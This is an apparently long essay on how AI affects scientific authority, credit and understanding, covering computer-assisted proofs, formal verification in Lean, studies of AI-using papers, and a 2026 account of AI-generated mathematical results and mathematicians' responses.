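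Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of the five, and they are also where AI systems look strongest.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority, which a machine might meet. An authority must be much better placed than a particular person to find the truth about a particular subject, and must be able and prepared to help. The person must also correctly recognise this. Brandt is therefore an authority on soil bacteria for the farmer, but perhaps not for a rival specialist. Lange thinks reliability is what matters and an authority doesn't need beliefs, so some AI systems that diagnose diseases from scans may already qualify.

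People also defer to systems that haven't earned deference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that chatbots seem more human and more knowledgeable when they display a chain of reasoning, which encourages people to defer to them. It says legitimate authority depends on understanding well enough what the particular technology does.

### Authority, liability and control

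Epistemic authority is separate from both credit and legal responsibility. An anonymous referee has authority but receives no credit. If a hospital's AI system read scans more accurately than its doctors, patients would have good reason to believe the system, but they would still sue the hospital if the system missed a tumour. The head of a drug company may be liable for a drug's safety without knowing any pharmacology.

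An institution can have the power to choose which questions scientists study without being considered an expert on them. A ministry, for example, can fund research on soil instead of oceans. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that public institutions and affected communities should set the goals of research, while researchers judge hypotheses, methods and evidence. It opposes letting AI take over the choice of goals, even if AI could predict perfectly what people wanted. Similarly, a perfect prediction of an election couldn't replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from the voting.

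On this view, an AI system might deserve to be believed about which bacteria break down a pesticide without deserving any say in whether to study pesticides. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that the line isn't always clear. How much evidence a regulator should demand before approving a pesticide depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment.

### Two proofs and a weather forecast

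Scientists trusted calculations they couldn't follow long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which took more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem wasn't a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could read through and check all of it. Part of the argument was in effect an experiment with a computer. Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs but later starts to write that a proof is too long to include and that he has verified it himself. The other Martians admire him so much that they accept this,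 and "Simon says" becomes a standard way to justify a theorem. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same logic, and that anyone who accepts the computer but rejects Simon needs strong evidence that the computer is more reliable.

Mathematicians gradually got that evidence. A student who checked about 40% of one part of the proof by hand found a mistake, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s another team found a simpler proof with 633 cases, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version verified with the proof-checking program Coq. Heidari and Mohseni add that people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. The evidence settled whether the theorem was true. Tymoczko was still right that mathematicians were relying on a machine, but they now had excellent reasons to rely on it.

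Computer simulation raised the same problem in other sciences. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know all the steps relevant to whether it should be trusted. The process is *essentially* opaque if the limits of the human mind prevent the person from ever knowing them all. A weather model is opaque in this stronger sense, since nobody could follow its billions of calculations in a lifetime.

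No single event settled the dispute over simulation. Forecasters trust weather models largely because they can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. Engineers run their programs on simplified problems with known solutions and change the assumptions to see how much the answer changes. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that checks like these can justify belief in a simulation even if its workings stay opaque. Such checks work less well for a forecast of the climate in 2100, which nobody can compare with the outcome for decades, so climate scientists rely more on past climates and on the physics.

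In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that referees were unable to check completely. Johannes Kepler had suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales's proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a dozen referees, who worked on it for years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations, and that they had run out of energy.

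The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway. Hales wasn't satisfied with 99% certainty and had already started a project to verify the proof formally, using programs that, like Lean, check every step. He and his collaborators finished in 2014. More refereeing probably wouldn't have settled the matter, because the referees' problem was the amount of checking, which doesn't tire a machine.

### What a proof checker can't check

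Formal verification greatly reduces what readers have to trust. They still have to trust the checker, which is easier if it is small and many people have examined it. The bigger risk is that the checker has verified a different theorem from the one people care about.

Lean, the proof checker that mathematicians now use most with AI, shows how easily this can happen. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *n* − 5 is at least 0 for every natural number *n*. This is true under Lean's definition but false under ordinary subtraction, which a reader might assume. A theorem can also be true but useless. If its assumptions contradict each other, it applies to nothing, and a computer can prove any conclusion from them.

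According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the review that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof still needed in September 2026 included checking that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim. The statement and its definitions may fill only a page or two, but the reader has to know the subject well enough to notice a slightly wrong definition.

People also have to judge whether a verified theorem is interesting and whether it applies outside mathematics. A proof about an equation for how pesticides spread through soil doesn't establish that the equation describes real soil. Most of what Brandt wants to know can't be formally verified, so she has to rely on the other kinds of evidence.

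### Should authority follow the record?

One tempting answer is to treat people and machines alike and believe whichever is right more often:

1. When several sources disagree, people should believe the one most likely to be right.
2. The best evidence of how likely a source is to be right is its measured record on similar questions.
3. On some scientific questions, an AI system has a better record than any human expert.
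4. So on those questions, people should believe the AI system over the experts, including themselves.

Lange calls a strong version of this view *AI preemptionism*. It holds that the system's answer should replace your own reasons, since mixing in weaker evidence tends to make you less accurate.

Suppose Brandt and an AI system each judge whether 100 bacterial strains can break down a pesticide. She is right 80% of the time and the system 95%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 23 strains, and she will be right on only 4 of those. If she always defers, she gets 95 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 87 or 88. She can do better than 95 only if she can tell some of those 4 strains from the other 19, which she might do if she knows, for example, that a few samples thawed in the post.

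This is roughly why Lange rejects preemptionism. He would have users withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself
- there are signs that it is biased or keeps making the same error
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider

Otherwise, they should defer. Lange presents this as a way of weighing all the evidence, but in practice it comes close to preemptionism with four exceptions. The exceptions are good, but users can apply them only if they keep thinking about the question and know where the system has proved reliable, which is hard for a novice.

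Lange also worries that AI systems give none of the warning signs that human experts do, such as hesitation. This is less true now, because current models often express doubt and explain their answers. But an explanation helps only readers who can check it. If *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* is right, explanations may make other readers too trusting.

The second premise of the argument needs the most care, because scientists mostly want answers to questions that nobody has answered. A record on known questions may not transfer to new ones. It also takes a lot of checking to establish a good record. If an expert checks *n* independent answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about

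3 / n

A model that gives 300 answers without an error could still have an error rate of 1%. If each answer is a paper that takes three working days to check, checking all 300 would take one person about four years, and the company would have replaced the model long before then.

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured capability doesn't go out of date the way a measured limitation does, because later models add to it. This is reasonable for average performance. But they also say capability is uneven across tasks, so a new model could be better overall and worse at the one thing Brandt needs.

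It is also hard to know how reliable human experts are, and there is usually less data on them. Nobody has measured how often Brandt is right about soil bacteria, and people believe her mainly because of her training, her papers and her colleagues' opinion of her. If reliability were measured, quite a few professors might turn out to be less reliable than people assume.

It also matters who runs the test. If a company tries 1,000 problems, solves 50 and publishes only those, its published record is perfect even though it succeeded 5% of the time. A formal proof is valid however many failures came before it, but to judge an empirical claim, such as one about soil, readers need to know how the company decided which results to publish. An outside tester would have to choose the questions, keep the answers secret and publish the failures. Otherwise companies will train their models to do well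 on the test, an example of Goodhart's law.

### Correct but not understood

Heidari and Mohseni assume away all these problems by imagining an oracle that answers every question correctly without explaining why. Most people would use its answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But they argue that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world, and that an archive of correct answers nobody can explain doesn't achieve it.

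They divide understanding into three abilities. A community has to be able to explain a claim, to challenge it and reject it if necessary, and to keep doing so without depending completely on a particular AI system. They call a claim *verified* if people have checked it by an accepted method, such as replication or a proof checker. It becomes *understood* once members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it.

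Heidari and Mohseni argue that people can use a verified treatment while scientists work out why it works. They are responding to the objection that insisting on understanding could lead to deaths if AI found a cure that nobody could explain. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation, and they still use lithium that way. But an unexplained finding should be labelled as not yet understood, and so should any argument that relies on it. Funders should pay for work to explain these findings, starting with those whose failure would do the most damage or that many other findings depend on.

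Another objection is that people already rely on things they don't understand. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that someone else usually can, such as the statistician who wrote the program, but that there may be nobody to ask about a result an AI system found.

Suppose agents find an additive that keeps Brandt's bacterium working in cold soil, and trials on fifty farms confirm it. A farmer with similar soil can reasonably use it, but one with salty soil can't learn much from the trials because none of the fifty farms had salty soil. If Brandt discovers that the additive protects the cell's outer membrane, and that salt undoes that protection, she can warn the second farmer without running another trial. Understanding is useful because it can guide decisions in cases where there is no track record. The claim that understanding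 is valuable in itself may be true, but it is unlikely to persuade a finance ministry, so the argument from usefulness seems stronger.

An AI system might also supply the explanation. Heidari and Mohseni have no objection, provided people learn it. For papers in which AI did much of the work, they suggest checking that people have learned it through the examinations, talks and replies to referees that universities and journals already use to test understanding.

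### Illusions of understanding

People may believe they have learned the explanation when they haven't. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI could lead to a kind of science that produces more and understands less. They describe three illusions:

- In the *illusion of explanatory depth*, a scientist overestimates how well they understand something. A model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may reveal little about what causes it.
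- In the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- In the *illusion of objectivity*, scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers and training data.

The last two accompany what Messeri and Crockett call monocultures, after farms that grow a single crop and are efficient until a disease arrives that the crop can't resist. A *monoculture of knowing* forms when one kind of method crowds out the others, and a *monoculture of knowers* forms when one standpoint does. For example, if soil scientists all turned to questions that suit large datasets, fewer of them might spend a season talking to farmers, and nobody would notice what they had missed.

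There is experimental evidence for the first illusion. Messeri and Crockett cite a study in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who used AI to answer test questions.

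Most of that evidence comes from the general public and students. Scientists working in their own field might be harder to fool. Messeri and Crockett accept that the risk may be low when researchers use AI for something they could do themselves. The risk is probably highest when Brandt uses AI for statistics she never learned.

*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that illusions are only part of the problem. An institution can count a complete-looking AI text as a "research achievement" even if everyone involved knows how a language model works. An overconfident researcher does less harm if the paper labels the AI's suggestion as a lead and keeps the counterexamples. Training scientists to doubt themselves would therefore help less if committees kept rewarding finished text.

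How the AI gives advice may also affect whether monocultures form. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates research teams whose strategies are sets of yes-or-no decisions, where the value of one decision could depend on several others. Each team could change decisions within its speciality, copy a more successful neighbour, or ask an AI system about computational decisions.

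When the AI gave every team the same advice, it helped only if teams used it moderately and their computational decisions didn't depend much on their other decisions. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Suppose one growth medium works best for bacteria at 25 degrees and another at 5 degrees. A system that recommends the medium with the better average result may recommend the first to everyone, including laboratories that study cold soil. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only on the same kinds of problem. Advice that took account of each team's other decisions helped on a much wider range of problems.

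A chatbot can give advice of this last kind if researchers describe their situation fully. But Brandt might not think to mention that her growth chambers run slightly warm, because everyone in her lab knows it.

### Forty-one million papers

The largest attempt to measure whether AI narrows science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Measured against the decisions of human experts, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of papers using AI that were flagged. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or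 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. There were other differences too:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Established scientists per team | 3.58 | 4.01 |
| Expected years until a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 | 8.70 |
| Inequality of citations between papers (0 = equal, 1 = one paper gets them all) | 0.754 | 0.690 |

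The career advantages may be partly an artefact, because productive people have more chances to count as AI users even if AI doesn't help them. The same problem affects the study of preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage in papers and citations persisted among scientists with similar early careers, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

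To measure how much ground the papers covered, they had another language model turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, as Qian and colleagues did with grant abstracts. They took random samples of 1,000 papers with AI and 1,000 without, found the centre of each sample, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here *pᵢ* is the position of a paper and *c* is the centre. After repeating this 1,000 times in each field, they found that the typical extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Of the more than 200 subfields, over 70% showed a smaller extent, as did all six disciplines.

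The 4.63% figure is a distance, not the share of scientific topics that have disappeared. It depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample, although a second measure that uses the whole distribution also showed more clustering. The comparison is between papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and those that used AI were under 1% of the total, so science as a whole may not have narrowed at all. Some of the clustering could also come from shared vocabulary, since many abstracts of papers that used AI mention neural networks whatever their subject.

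Hao and colleagues also measured *follow-on engagement*, which is how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other. If *n* papers cite the original and *k* pairs of them are linked by a citation, it is

2k / (n(n − 1))

Suppose 20 papers cite Brandt's. They form 190 pairs, and if 19 of these pairs are linked, engagement is 10%. Engagement was 22% lower for papers that used AI, which would leave about 15 linked pairs here. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people build on the same famous paper without engaging with each other's work, and sometimes duplicate it.

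However, they also found that the papers citing a given AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing a paper without AI. A single AI paper therefore seems to inspire slightly more varied work, even though AI papers as a group are more alike.

The best explanation they found for the narrowing was that scientists used AI disproportionately in areas where plenty of data already existed. A topic's popularity and funding made little difference. If the availability of data does explain the narrowing, AI that supplies missing data might broaden research instead. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They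 have not yet found a similar change in early drug development.

The narrowing also seems to conflict with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that authors who write with AI cite more books and newer, less famous papers, but the two studies measured different things. The AI that Hao and colleagues studied was mostly older methods of analysing data, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, and their evidence on language models is preliminary. A biologist could easily use a chatbot to find an obscure book and still work on the same large dataset as everyone else.

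### Who writes the summary

Someone who relies on a chatbot to find obscure books will find only those it mentions. Suppose Brandt asks an AI system what is known about bacteria and pesticides, and it summarises sixty papers by describing four. If most people in her field ask the same system, those four papers will seem to represent what is known. Seskir argues that which sources and disagreements such summaries include will affect which work gets attention, so whoever controls the summaries will have some control over the field.

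Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence that the design of a search tool affects what people read. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing search in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to Google users. The papers they opened were also about two months newer. Most people would welcome this particular change, but neither arXiv nor its readers chose it.

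Textbook authors and journal editors have always had this kind of power, but readers usually knew who they were and could compare one textbook with another. A company can change overnight how its system ranks sources without telling anyone, and users may never find out. Messeri and Crockett make a similar point about scientific tools in general. Building a tool involves dozens or even hundreds of judgements that people who only use it cannot see.

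Seskir proposes that research communities maintain their own AI-supported summaries, in a cross between a journal and Wikipedia. Agents could suggest revisions, but named editors or specialists would be responsible for them, and readers could see who had contributed what and why a summary had changed. A publisher, a scholarly society, a public funder or an AI company could own such a service. Seskir thinks the important question is whether researchers who fell out with the owner could take their work elsewhere. That is a good test, and most of the AI tools scientists use today would probably fail it.

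### What universities could vouch for

Chesterman and Loy think these changes threaten what they call *academic authority*, the standing of universities and scholarly communities to judge knowledge independently of political and commercial power. This authority comes more from shared practices, such as peer review and openness about methods, than from individual brilliance. It weakens when scientists depend on company-held models they can't inspect or reproduce.

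Important science, including much of the Scientific Revolution, has often happened outside universities. Bell Labs, part of the American telephone company AT&T, contributed to at least nine Nobel prizes. Chesterman and Loy reply that such companies nearly always worked with academic institutions and drew on publicly funded research, whereas AI companies rely increasingly on their own data and computing.

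They want universities to judge research, keep records of where data and results came from, and act as a counterweight to private interests, rather than compete on discovery. This would include rewarding replication in hiring, documenting how AI contributed to a result, and auditing the models that scientists use.

Universities are not obviously good at all these tasks. For decades they based much of their judgment on publication counts and impact factors, and they don't have enough referees for the papers they already have. Their independence is also limited, since Chesterman and Loy note that governments can use research funding to force universities to comply. Auditing a company's model also requires the company's cooperation, and a company that can refuse access can influence what the auditors find.

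But universities constantly produce results that no AI system has read, and these would make a good test of reliability. Brandt could give an independent tester her measurements from cold soil before she published them. The tester would ask several AI systems and a few soil scientists to predict the results, then publish everyone's scores. If a thousand laboratories each contributed one result a year, scientists would soon have a reasonable idea of whom to believe about what. However, Brandt would have to keep her results secret until the test was over, and a rival might publish first.

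## Mathematics in 2026: when AI companies produce the results

Mathematicians can find out whether an AI system is right without running a long experiment. If the system writes its proof in Lean, a computer can do almost all of the checking. This makes mathematics a good test case, because objections to a theorem that a computer has verified must be about something other than whether it is true. In most sciences, an argument about who deserves credit for an AI result soon becomes an argument about whether the result is true.

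### A declaration, then an announcement without details

In autumn 2025, about 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University to discuss how technology would affect mathematics. Participants later wrote the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. Sloman (2026) reported on 2 June, in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that the declaration calls for researchers to disclose their use of AI and for every paper to be peer reviewed. It also asks for public funding and legal help so that universities can compete with companies.

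Mathematicians worried that AI proofs contain subtle errors, which are harder to spot than a person's. They also complained that language models repeat people's ideas without attribution and that companies keep important details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Editors were already struggling to meet the demand for peer review because they were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

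Companies became slightly more open over the summer. When OpenAI published ten proofs with Lean versions, Willison (2026) called this a decent level of transparency, but wanted to see the prompts and to know how many problems the model had failed to solve. On 21 September, two weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the same model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but gave no details. For the next 15 days, anyone working on a well-known open problem had to wonder whether a company already had the solution.

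OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to create an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), or AGMAI. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, all winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The members are unpaid and have no power over companies' decisions.

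### What mathematicians asked for

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A "clear plurality" of respondents supported them, which could mean fewer than half. People with strong opinions were also probably more likely to reply.

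The document begins with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest is advice for companies that do it anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, they should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the proof, the company should make it as readable as its models can, then pay for the remaining work.

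The reasoning resembles the case for making polluters pay. A company that releases a proof nobody understands gets the publicity, while mathematicians have to work out what the proof means. AGMAI also wants mathematicians to decide how to do this work without direction from the companies.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) explains why understanding matters even to people who only want answers. Without it, they often can't tell what they need to know, so they can't simply send mathematicians a question.

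On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes how the company drew on AGMAI's advice, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the release four days later. OpenAI had followed some of the recommendations much more closely than others:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, while it looks at alternatives |
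| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Both for ten results |
| State the time and computing cost of every result | An average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of results |
| Say how many similar problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted, with 372 results |
| Pay for work on understanding the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

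OpenAI didn't accept the request to stop. It says it has to keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists, and that it is working to release the model behind these results.

The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics published its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The association accuses OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its central premise. It denies that the release advances mathematics and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company.

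In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) is just as critical but less alarmed. Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem takes on a duty to explain it and say which ideas are new, and that OpenAI neglected this duty. Huiberts adds that a journal would have sent the papers back, and that experts would soon have found similar results with or without AI. But Leech and colleagues suggest that 6 October may have been the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. Even if it was, the papers could still deserve rejection for being badly written.

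### What was wrong with the papers

OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Leech and colleagues report that it claimed full solutions for 63% of the families, or about 234, and only special cases for another 27%. Huiberts calls splitting the results into so many papers salami-slicing, a practice that made publication counts unreliable when people did it.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026) explains what went wrong. One proof used +1 for a quantity that should have been −1 under the paper's own conventions. With the right sign, a count that was supposed to be zero was not, so the theorem the argument relied on didn't apply. Two other manuscripts used the same construction and also failed. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but more than half of the results had no complete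 Lean proof.

Other faults don't affect whether a theorem is true. The write-ups can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations, according to *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), which on 24 October invited students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to help revise them. It gives no count of the papers with these problems. Huiberts adds that OpenAI sometimes promised code and didn't include it.

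The invitation doesn't mention pay. AGMAI had asked companies to search the literature and improve the writing so that mathematicians wouldn't have to do it afterwards. Checking the 719 remaining manuscripts at three working days each would take one person more than eight years, and rewriting them would take longer.

Volunteers also get little credit for this work under the priority rule. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes recording separately who generated a proof, who verified it and who made it understandable. Someone who turns fifty pages of AI output into five clear ones has made a real contribution, even though the theorem was already public. Trombetti's site, ProofForum, lets people post AI proofs for others to correct and explain. In November, MathHelm (2026) opened another place to discuss AI-generated papers. Mathematicians gained three such projects in about two months,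 and may have to search all of them to find out whether anyone has checked a particular proof.

### One result and one student

Ilse Kramer, a hypothetical doctoral student, has spent two years on a problem in group theory. On 7 October she finds a solution among OpenAI's manuscripts. The solution is a typical one, so a single agent probably produced it from a single prompt, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

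Under the priority rule OpenAI gets the credit, although its model has no use for credit and the person who prompted it did very little. In *No. 031*, Torres (2026) describes a proposal by the mathematician Max Lieblich to treat AI contributions like human ones, with co-authorship for substantial help. That would tell readers where the proof came from, but it wouldn't help Kramer get a job. She could benefit more from the view of Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), who argue in *AI and Mathematical Research* that a published result alone is no longer enough to judge a researcher's competence. A committee that followed their advice would also have to ask what she had learned in those two years.

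OpenAI paid for the computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000 for an average result. The model attempted nearly eleven problems for each one it solved, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still far less than two years of a student's salary. But Kramer's university also got a trained group theorist, and nobody has yet paid to have OpenAI's proof checked.

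If the result is among the 42% with a complete Lean proof, a computer has checked the argument. But as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that any of the formal statements matched the original problems. Kramer, who lost most from the result, is probably one of the few people who could check this quickly, and may therefore end up doing it unpaid.

It is less clear who can judge whether the result is important. The release included solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but Leech and colleagues note that AI systems drew up that ranking. Alfes and colleagues insist that the mathematical community should judge importance, and that a problem shouldn't become significant because it is convenient for testing or advertising AI. Mathematicians disagree among themselves, though, and the Association for Human Mathematics can't settle the question by rejecting all the results.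 Mathematicians usually learn whether a theorem is important slowly, by seeing whether anyone uses it.

Kramer could start a new problem, but she might tell fewer people about it. Willison quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that even a rumour of someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. This gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Huiberts says ChatGPT users had already found some of the October results and were writing them up when OpenAI published them. Huiberts doesn't allege theft but thinks it looks bad for a supplier of scientific software to scoop its customers.

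Alfes and colleagues compare the danger to front-running in finance, where a broker trades ahead of a client's order. They want AI companies to put barriers between users' unpublished work and the companies' own research, and to let outsiders audit those barriers. Without an audit, Kramer has to trust the company's assurance that the work is kept separate.

Knowing which problems OpenAI's model failed to solve might help Kramer more than its successes. The model produced no result on more than 3,600 of the problems it attempted. AGMAI asked only for the number of failures, but a list would show Kramer which problems are still hard for AI. The list might be out of date within months, though, and a doctorate takes years.

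### A proof that nobody can read

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day, using several proof checkers. Comparable confirmation of the Kepler conjecture took 16 years.

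Nobody has a readable version of the proof. Romero (2026) says in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". It is about a thousand times as long as the text of Hales's proof. At 50 pages a day, reading it would take about 20 years of full-time work.

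Credit is easier to assign here than for most of the October results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Alpöge as saying he found the proof "working with Claude". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Claude made a vital suggestion near the end, but Alpöge says he guided the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. This is much more guidance than the encouraging prompts behind Claude's partial result in August. Alpöge can explain the strategy and stands to lose his reputation if the proof is wrong, so he seems to be a proper author of the idea, even if nobody can answer for each of the 17 million lines.

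Nobody disputes that the result is important either. The remaining question is whether a proof without understanding is worth having. Cohn is right that answers aren't the main goal of mathematics, but this answer is immediately useful. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need that assumption. Most of the October results probably don't settle an assumption that so many other theorems rely on, so their value depends more on someone explaining the method.

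AI proofs don't have to be unreadable. The paper that Claude signed twelve days later was five pages long.

### Paying the people who judge

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians cope with AI. 凤凰网 reports that each company pledged $5 million, so the foundation is presumably contributing the other $5 million. Anthropic's share includes computing and access to Claude as well as money.

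Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's pledge as a response to its critics, though the company had already promised to fund workshops when it released the manuscripts. The pledge is less than the roughly $6.5 million a customer might have paid for the Navier–Stokes run alone.

Fifteen million dollars is a lot of money for mathematicians. At $500 a day, checking each of the 719 manuscripts for three days would cost about $1.1 million. Experts' time is harder to find than the money, because a specialist who spends a month on OpenAI's papers has a month less for students and other people's work.

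EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) says the foundation will choose which proposals to support. AGMAI wanted a similar arrangement, in which existing nonprofits would decide who gets the companies' money. But the effort is also meant to help researchers develop standards for reviewing AI results. Torres points out that the companies providing the tools are therefore helping to fund the standards that will govern them.

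Company money can't easily influence a proof checker's verdict, because the software accepts or rejects the same proof whoever paid for it. Money could more easily influence standards that require judgement, such as how much a company must disclose or what counts as adequate citation. Mathematicians who rely on free access to Claude, for example, might hesitate to recommend that journals refuse results from models outsiders can't use. Company money can also affect what people study. A grant to explain OpenAI's proofs pays mathematicians to work on problems that OpenAI chose, even if the company has no role in selecting the recipients.

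Other industries also help pay for their own scrutiny. American drug companies, for example, pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines. The law requires those fees, so a company can't stop paying because it dislikes the reviewers' decisions. But OpenAI and Anthropic could decline to renew their support for the foundation. The foundation would be more independent if it collected several years' money in advance. It could also fund some of the companies' critics, including mathematicians who refuse to use AI.

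### What doesn't carry over to other sciences

In almost every other field, checking whether results are correct would be the hardest part, though it was the easy part in mathematics. If a company released 372 findings about soil bacteria, no program could verify which were true. Brandt would need about 14 years to test them all with her current growth chambers.

Mistakes in other fields would also last longer and do more harm. OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts within a day, and they probably harmed nobody. A false claim about a drug can take years to overturn, and patients may be taking the drug in the meantime. Social scientists can rerun an AI system's analysis of how people voted, but they sometimes can't repeat the study itself, because an election can't be held again.

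Unpublished failures also matter more in these fields than in mathematics. If a company tested 4,000 useless diets at the usual 5% significance level, about 200 would appear to have an effect by chance. Readers who saw only those 200 could not tell that they were useless.

Volunteers could start revising OpenAI's papers because they needed only a computer and spare time. Nobody can repeat a clinical trial that way, and a single large trial can cost more than the whole Simons programme. But laboratory scientists may have fewer disputes about credit, because people still do much of the physical work and can say exactly what they did.

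Mathematicians might also want to copy medicine, where journals and regulators generally require researchers to register clinical trials before they enrol patients, which makes failures harder to hide. In a similar register for mathematics, AI companies would list the problems they were about to attempt. Kramer would then have known in September that OpenAI's agents were working on her problem. However, she might have given up too soon, since the model made no progress on about nine in ten problems.
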